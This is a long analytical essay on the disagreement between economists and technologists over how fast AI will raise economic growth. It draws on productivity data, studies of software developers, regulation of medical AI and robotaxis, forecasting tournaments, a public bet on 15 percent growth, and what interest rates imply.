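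The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports a more encouraging figure over a longer period, with productivity growing 2.1 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. But 2.1 percent is also the average since 1947, and the recent period began three years before ChatGPT was released. Data revisions can also be as large as the effects economists are looking for. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped to raise measured growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, a bigger change than the whole effect Acemoglu forecasts for AI.

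The survey of workers gives a more direct estimate. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* shows the share of work hours saved rising from 1.4 percent in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If workers had turned all of the time saved into extra output, AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to output per hour. That is well within the range of economists' forecasts and too small to detect in the national statistics.

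The total time saving is small because people use AI for so little of their work. In the same figures, work that would have taken about 8.5 percent of hours without AI took 6.3 percent with it, a saving of roughly 26 percent. That nearly matches the 27 percent Acemoglu drew from early trials.

Even half a point may be too high. The survey asks people how much longer their work would have taken without AI, and people are bad at judging this. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025) suggests that some workers spend the saved time on leisure at their desks, which makes them better off without raising output.

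In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, again about half a point a year. They decide how much AI their firms buy, and their forecast is much closer to the economists' than to Amodei's.

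### Where programmers' gains go

Programming is the best place to look for large effects, because AI is very good at it and programmers adopted AI early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and measured output at each stage of making software.

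| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for inclusion) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 times |

A drop like this can occur when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a new feature takes ten days, four to write the code and six to decide what to build, review it, test it and release it. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the feature still takes 7.4 days, so the team ships only 35 percent more features. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at the next stage is 0.25. This is close to the values of 0.2 and 0.3 that Chad Jones uses for the whole economy, and it is based on data about AI rather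 than older machines.

Comparing 180 percent more commits with 30 percent more releases slightly overstates the gap. The commit figure includes agents that work alone on an assigned task, but the release figure excludes them because they cannot publish a release. Without these agents, commits rise by about 140 percent. Some of the increase in activity may also come from developers adopting a tool just as they get busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made 23 percent more commits.

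New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but people's total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of the four marketplaces in the study. Either the extra apps are poor or users take time to find them, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may be where AI is most valuable.

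He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests within a year. The company did not limit their use of AI. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. They cautiously estimate that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure, since output also rose for reasons they could not attribute to AI.

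Reviewers became the bottleneck. Each had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is reassuring, but the study did not measure the value of the added code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same overload at other organizations and warns that tired reviewers may skim or skip reviews, leaving problems for later. One company, StrongDM, forbids human review.

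The company used AI to relieve a bottleneck that AI had created within a year. This is some evidence for the technologists' claim that AI can help with its own installation. AI helped much less with old systems. Developers' output rose by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Most large firms have a lot of old systems, much as factory owners once had a lot of steam-powered equipment.

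The two research teams disagree about why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the effect among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose sharply when a new model came out. The other team, He and colleagues, found that gains grew as developers used AI more. They saw no extra gain for users after new models came out, but so few people were still working without AI that the researchers could easily have missed such a gain. In the St. Louis Fed column, experienced users also apply AI to more of their tasks. If experience matters most, better models alone won't remove the delay.

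Technologists also expect new firms built around AI to bypass slow, older ones. Younger firms use AI more, and businesses with one to four employees use it slightly more than those with five to nineteen. But firms with at least 250 employees account for 56 percent of American jobs, by Allen's figures. None of these surveys shows AI-run newcomers taking much business from these large firms yet, and the new apps that nobody uses suggest that lower production costs are not enough to win customers.

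### Medicine and self-driving cars

In medicine, getting permission to sell AI software is often the shortest delay in its adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI by 2025, and it aims to decide within 90 days of review time on products similar to ones already on sale. In April 2018 it authorized software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, and such tests got a dedicated billing code in January 2021. But a study of a large insurance database found only about 15,000 claims under that code by mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. The remaining obstacles were the cost of equipment, the difficulty of changing a clinic's routine, and doubts about whether the tests would pay for themselves.

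A new drug usually spends six to eight years in human trials, and the FDA then takes about a year to review the results. AI might design the drug in a week without shortening either step. Some of that time is avoidable. In 2020, companies with government funding took Covid vaccines from design to authorization in under a year by overlapping trial stages. Covid was also spreading quickly, so researchers didn't have to wait long for enough infections to test the vaccines. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia takes longer because researchers have to wait to see who develops the disease.

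Privacy rules and fear of mistakes affect AI use in more ordinary jobs. Measures of what AI can do predict that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 percent do, according to the St. Louis Fed. American privacy law lets a hospital share patient records with an AI supplier under a suitable contract, so the obstacle is mostly paperwork and liability rather than a ban.

AI Frontiers proposes watching whether AI use speeds up in regulated industries, which would mean that regulatory barriers are weakening. According to Kent Applied, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent between November 2025 and early October 2026, while the share of all businesses rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. Regulation is evidently not keeping AI out of clinics. But the survey question covers any use of AI, so a clinic that uses it to draft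 emails counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

State rules on self-driving cars vary enough to show how much regulation can delay adoption. Arizona imposed few conditions, and Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, about eight months after the company applied for permission. Other factors, including San Francisco's more difficult streets, also contributed to the rest of the nearly three-year gap between the two cities. New York still required a person behind the wheel in 2025, which in effect banned driverless taxis.

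Federal approval can also take years. Cars without a steering wheel need an exemption from safety standards, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. General Motors requested an exemption for a driverless shuttle in early 2022 and shelved the vehicle in 2024 without getting a decision. Sometimes a company holds back when no rule requires it. Aurora started running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025 and within weeks put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one.

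Regulation explains why New York had no driverless taxis, but robotaxis also spread slowly in places that allowed them, such as Phoenix. Waymo had only about 2,500 cars in the United States in late 2025, five years after opening in Arizona. It had to build and equip the cars, map cities and prove that the system was safe.

Technologists argue that places and firms that delay adopting AI lose out to rivals. For example, when California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars in December 2016, the company moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Fifteen months later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian there, and Arizona suspended the tests. Pressure inside companies has also had mixed results. At the firm in the study by He and colleagues, output barely changed when management announced its target, and rose only as developers gained experience with AI. The argument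 about rivalry is plausible for countries that fear falling behind militarily, but much less data supports it than supports the claim that AI spreads easily through existing devices.

### What GDP leaves out

Measured growth could stay low even if AI makes people much better off. GDP leaves out the value people get from a free service beyond what anyone pays for it, and statisticians struggle to put a price on better quality. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave American consumers $97 billion of such value in 2024, based on how much people would need to be paid to give it up. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives could end up mattering more than AI's effect on economic growth. GDP includes spending on medical treatment but not the value patients place on living longer.

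These omissions are real but too small to reconcile the two camps' forecasts. The $97 billion is about a third of 1 percent of GDP. If true growth were 10 percent a year and the statistics showed 2 percent, after ten years the statistics would be missing more than half of output, about $40 trillion a year at today's prices. Syverson made a similar calculation about the slowdown after 2004 and found that the unmeasured benefits of the internet were far too small to explain it.

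Mismeasurement matters more for economists' smaller forecasts. A few tenths of a percentage point a year in unmeasured training, better services or free advice could equal the entire effect that Acemoglu or the OECD forecasts. Measured growth can also overstate AI's benefits, because building data centers adds to GDP immediately, whether or not anyone makes good use of them.

### Delays and permanent limits

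Slow retraining, old software and missing billing codes delay growth from AI but don't permanently limit it. If these obstacles hold AI back for ten years and then disappear all at once, growth could eventually be as fast as technologists expect. If they disappear one firm at a time, as in the 1910s and 1920s, the same total gain is spread over more years, with a smaller boost to growth in each.

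Some constraints could either delay AI's effect on growth or limit it indefinitely. A law that requires a human driver or a doctor's signature lasts until legislators change it, and drivers and doctors will lobby against the change. Trials would still delay each new drug by years, but if AI produced many more good candidates, companies could test more of them at once, and the number of new drugs reaching patients each year could rise a great deal.

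Demand is harder to speed up. People have limited time to use apps, and a company that already has enough software won't pay much for twice as much. Programmers freed by AI can move to other work, but that takes time. Work that people refuse to accept from a machine would be a lasting limit on growth, but the adoption surveys and programmer studies don't yet show how much of it there is.

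## Persuasion studies, bets, incentives and changes of mind

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice organized long, careful discussions between superforecasters and experts on AI or other dangers, and the participants hardly changed their views. This suggests that they didn't disagree mainly because they hadn't heard each other's best arguments. Neither study had a group of economists, so the results are only indirect evidence about why economists and technologists disagree.

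### Two attempts at persuasion

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields including AI, nuclear war and pandemics took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Participants worked in teams, and the institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. For one question, they estimated the chance that world output would, in some year up to 2100, exceed its previous high by more than 15 percent. Hadshar, who analyzed the results with the institute, gives medians of 2.75 percent for superforecasters and 19 percent for experts.

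Some sources also give a figure of 25 percent for AI experts, but it is the median of only five people. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5 percent for the chance of such a year by 2100, close to the superforecasters' 3 percent. In the same survey, the AI experts' median for the chance by 2070 was 15 percent, when such a year was presented as the definition of "transformative AI." These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Estimates for such remote events evidently depend a lot on how the question is worded, so small gaps between groups mean little.

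Later events have not shown whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and views on long-run risks. Both groups were too cautious on at least one AI question. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

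The institute then tried a more intensive discussion with a smaller group. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 skeptics, who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, and 11 people who were worried about one. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. They debated online and held video calls in pairs. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, participants spent 25 to 100 hours each, with a median of 80 hours for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned group. The table gives some of their median forecasts.

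| Question | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| American growth averages at least 4% from 2023 to 2030 | 10% | 25% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 90% | 88% |
| By 2100, such AI exists but is not in wide use | 20% | 4% |

On the growth question, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 11.2 percent, below the concerned group's lowest of 15 percent. Yet the two groups agreed almost exactly that AI would surpass people at most mental work this century. The skeptics expected this to matter less because robots would lag behind, some important tasks would still need people, and society might choose not to use the technology widely. Timing may also explain some of the gap, since the growth question ended in 2070 and the question about AI's abilities ended in 2100.

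The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Over the two months, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

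Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. One member of the concerned group said the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point was about how long it takes to integrate AI into the economy. But the organizers picked people who disagreed strongly, and staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recommended many of the concerned group. People with less settled views might have changed their minds more.

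### Starting beliefs

In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy tries to explain why debate achieves so little. The essay has no byline, but its author mentions being a skeptic and taking part in the magazine's 2023 debate, in which Clancy was the skeptic. He thinks the arguments on both sides are weak evidence. When a growth model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, readers can keep whichever assumptions they already found plausible. In his view, people's forecasts come mostly from "a lifetime of evidence," almost none of it about AI.

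Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how this can happen. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a new AI result is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as it is otherwise. An economist who gave explosive growth a 5 percent chance before the result would move from odds of 5 to 95 to odds of 10 to 95, or 9.5 percent. A technologist who gave it a 40 percent chance would move from odds of 40 to 60 to odds of 80 to 60, or 57 percent. Both would have responded correctly to the same news, but the gap between them would have grown from 35 percentage points to about 48.

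Moving the economist from 5 to 40 percent would take evidence almost 13 times as likely under explosive growth as without it. Moving the median skeptic in the 2023 study from 2 percent to the concerned group's 43 percent would take evidence 37 times as likely. A single argument about a growth model is rarely that strong, but evidence can accumulate. Ten independent results, each twice as likely under explosive growth, would move the economist from 5 to 98 percent and the technologist from 40 to almost 100. If the two differed only in their starting beliefs, enough evidence would bring them together.

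Clancy's own views fit his explanation. In the 2023 debate in Asterisk, he put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent, assuming AI becomes able to do most or all of what people do. After three more years of rapid AI progress, he still called himself a skeptic and thought both sides were repeating the same arguments.

Still, the participants in the 2023 study differed in what they counted as evidence as well as in their starting beliefs. If at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger by 2030, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25 to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's would not change. Of the events that could happen by 2030, each group expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several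 steps.

Economists and technologists may differ in a similar way. In 2023 Clancy doubted that growth models could be trusted so far outside the conditions they were built to explain, whereas Besiroglu relied on them to predict what would happen when AI replaced human labor. People who disagree about how much a model can prove are more likely to converge if economic growth starts to change than if they read more models.

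### Whether economists know what AI can do

In the institute's 2026 survey, economists and AI specialists gave rapid AI progress nearly the same odds. This counts against the simpler charge that economists have not kept up with AI, since they should then think rapid progress much less likely than specialists do. It doesn't prove that the economists knew as much about AI.

Some economists who expect moderate growth clearly follow AI. Luis Garicano, of the London School of Economics, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the latest models had removed any reasonable doubt about AI's importance, and mentioned Claude Code and the falling share prices of software companies. He expects big productivity gains and faster growth, but less growth than many people in Silicon Valley predict. He said that even if AI invents many cancer drugs, each must still go through years of clinical trials.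 Moll and Imas also think highly of AI and forecast moderate growth.

The direct test would be to show a randomly chosen half of a group of economists what current AI models can do, then compare the two halves' growth forecasts. None of the surveys described here did this. The closest substitute is to follow people who answer questions about AI every month, as members of the LEAP panel do. Between the first and eighth rounds, the share of its experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. Among superforecasters, the most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" in the first round to "technology of the century".

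People who follow AI therefore come to expect more from it, but they can do so without expecting explosive growth. Electricity was arguably the most important technology of the last century, and growth stayed near 2 percent.

Unfamiliarity with AI probably explains some forecasts, particularly those based on what AI could do in 2023. But it is a poor explanation for economists who use AI every day, accept the capability forecasts and still expect growth of 4 percent.

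### People who differ from their group

Several economists know AI unusually well, but their growth figures range from 4 to 5 percent in Moll's baseline to 18 percent in a simulation by Korinek. Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, is closer to Moll.

Some technologists also expect little change in growth. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that he expected AI to blend into the existing growth trend of about 2 percent a year. He pointed out that computers and the iPhone had changed daily life without a visible effect on GDP. At the other extreme, Besiroglu told his Stanford audience that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a 40 percent chance of a Dyson sphere by 2040, according to Alma Mater. A Dyson sphere is a vast structure around the Sun that collects its energy.

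Ege Erdil co-wrote one of the main papers on explosive growth, but he expects a longer wait than many technologists do. On an Epoch AI podcast, he and a colleague disagreed by a factor of two or three about how long it would take to reach milestones such as sustained growth above 5 percent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Moll and Imas could accept that date without changing much of their forecast, which covers only the next 10 to 15 years.

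Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel instead predicted that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. Someone who believes in strong bottlenecks could change their mind about AI's future abilities in the same way and barely raise their growth forecast.

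Economists have also begun to take seriously the possibility that AI will disrupt the job market, according to Ben Casselman of *The New York Times*. He wrote in 2026 that they had often treated AI's effects with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness," in a passage quoted by the blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger. Casselman found that most economists still saw little sign of disruption.

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 people, including 15 Nobel laureates as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint statement calling for urgent action on AI's economic effects (BNN Bloomberg, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact*, 2026). Brynjolfsson's lab organized the four-sentence statement, which said that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and do so "over a vastly shorter time frame" (Hürriyet Daily News,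 *Economists warn of AI's impacts on economy, jobs*). Lichtenberg's *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026) describes the economists as admitting that they are flying blind.

The statement shows that many prominent economists no longer dismiss a very large effect, but not that they expect double-digit growth. They wrote only of what AI "may" and "could" do and named no growth rate. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is less extreme than it sounds. Britain took roughly a century after 1750 to double its income per person, and doubling it in 15 years would take growth of 4.7 percent a year, which is within Moll and Imas's baseline.

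### Incentives and professional habits

Each camp also has a theory about what distorts the other's judgment. In his Stanford talk, Besiroglu said that economists prefer simple models they can check against existing data, so they dismiss full automation as speculation. He added that they usually study what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper and spreads, and pay less attention to entirely new abilities.

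This describes the task-based estimates well, since Acemoglu started from what language models could do in 2023. It is less fair to growth theorists, because economists themselves worked out the mathematics of explosive growth, and Jones and Tonetti included it among their simulations.

Reputation may also make economists cautious. An economist who wrongly forecasts 20 percent growth will stand out, whereas one who forecasts 2 percent before growth takes off will be wrong along with many others. If this fear lowered published forecasts a lot, economists should predict much faster growth anonymously. The Forecasting Research Institute reported its survey answers without names, and the economists' median forecast was only about half a percentage point above most official ones. That difference is consistent with some public caution but is far too small to explain the gap with Amodei. The comparison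 can't show whether economists anchor on past growth, because that habit would affect anonymous forecasts as much as public ones.

Moll and Imas suspect that technologists extrapolate too much from their own surroundings, and the programming studies make this plausible. Someone who sees colleagues producing several times as much code can easily overestimate how much AI is changing work in hospitals and building firms. But a technologist might reply that software is changing first and other industries will follow.

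Motivated reasoning is another possible explanation, because AI companies need investors who believe in enormous returns. Besiroglu's company, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI to do office jobs, also has a stake. But financial interest does not explain the whole pattern. In the LEAP survey, computer scientists expected rapid AI progress to bring faster growth by 2030 than industry and policy professionals did. Anthropic has a strong interest in high forecasts, but Amodei's prediction of 10 percent unemployment is poor publicity, and the company's economists have published some modest forecasts.

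There is almost no direct evidence about motives. Current accounts rely on anecdotes and on what people in each position would naturally believe. A useful study might compare people's forecasts before and after they join an AI company, or the forecasts of employees with large and small shareholdings. Showing that someone has a motive would not show that their forecast is wrong.

At the end of his talk, Besiroglu asked what would change economists' minds. He suggested large, transparent experiments to measure how well AI does white-collar work in realistic settings. These could settle disputes about AI's abilities, but they would not show how firms and customers would respond.

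### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 Moll used social media to propose a bet, and five people, including Moll, agreed terms within two days. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet that American output per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho took the other side. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

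| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if inflation-adjusted GDP per person in any quarter is 15 percent or more above the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession does not count. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The loser pays in inflation-adjusted dollars. Nobody has put money aside, so the bet relies on the participants' reputations.

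If p is the probability of fast growth, the fast-growth side breaks even when its expected winnings equal its expected losses:

p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000

This gives p = 20 percent. Someone who cares only about expected winnings should take the fast-growth side if they think the chance is higher than that, and the other side if they think it is lower. MacAskill and Moll could therefore agree to the bet without either believing the chance is 20 percent. MacAskill could believe it is 25 or 80 percent, and Moll could believe it is 15 or 0.1 percent.

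Even the claim that one side puts the chance of explosive growth above 20 percent and the other below it needs qualifying, because money may be worth less to people in a booming economy. If a dollar were worth only half as much after explosive growth, the break-even probability would rise to 33 percent for both sides. Someone who thought the chance was 25 percent might then sensibly bet against it. MacAskill's position differs because Moll would pay any winnings of his to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

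The threshold is also too high to separate most of the forecasts in this dispute. If the economy grew by 12 percent a year, Amodei's range would be right, yet Moll would win the bet. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in a year, or about 15 percent per person, so even that would be close to the threshold. But growth has to reach the threshold in only one year. In official figures, which begin in 1929, US growth has been that fast only during the war boom of the early 1940s.

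The bet is useful mainly because it commits both sides to a clear, public test within eight years. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. But the five volunteers are not a representative sample of either camp, and only one is a prominent growth skeptic from economics.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a much larger set of bets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *AGI and the EMH* that interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some reason to borrow. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. Investors who expected AI to kill everyone would also have little reason to save.

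The standard formula is:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is expected growth. The term ρ measures how much people prefer having money now to having it later, partly because they might die before they can spend it. The σ here measures how strongly people want to keep their spending steady over time, not the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

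Actual rates are nowhere near that. At the end of 2022, the American government could borrow for 10 or 30 years at a real rate of 1.6 percent. By mid-2025, the rates had risen to roughly 2 percent for 10 years and 2.6 percent for 30. Some of that rise may reflect hopes for AI, but government borrowing and central banks' response to inflation could also explain it. Chow and colleagues found that real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to be higher before periods of faster growth. Based on that pattern, a 10-year rate of 1.6 percent corresponds to average growth of about 2.6 percent over the following decade. They warn that the data cover only about 20 to 30 years and do not prove cause and effect.

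Low interest rates are stronger evidence against investors being certain of explosive growth than against their seeing a modest chance of it. If investors think there is a 10 percent chance of a growth explosion, they still value a bond for what it will pay in the other 90 percent of cases, so its price can fall by only about 10 percent. On a 30-year bond, that barely changes the yearly interest rate. The table illustrates this by applying the same formula to investors who think growth will be either 30 percent, starting at once and lasting until the bond matures, or 2 percent. A later start would make the effects smaller.

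| Chance of explosive growth | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 31% | 31% |

A 20 percent chance of explosive growth, the break-even point in the bet, would add only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year rate. Changes in saving habits or government debt could easily hide an increase that small. The formula also predicts a rate of 3 percent with no explosion, which is higher than the actual rates, so it cannot measure small probabilities reliably. The 10-year rate is more informative, because a rate of about 2 percent would be hard to reconcile with a widespread belief among investors that growth will probably explode within a few years.

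Uneven gains from AI would weaken the argument, because people who did not expect to get richer would keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30 percent growth could hardly occur without benefiting most of the economy. They also doubt that share prices are a better guide, because faster growth comes with higher interest rates, which can push share prices down.

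They allow that investors may be wrong. If so, anyone who foresees explosive growth could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates will rise. They estimate that the potential profit is at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. A profit that large is a good reason to take the forecast implied by bond prices seriously, though few investors can afford to hold such a bet for decades. That forecast is also not fully independent of economists' views, because bond investors look at the same record of steady growth and read many of the same forecasts.
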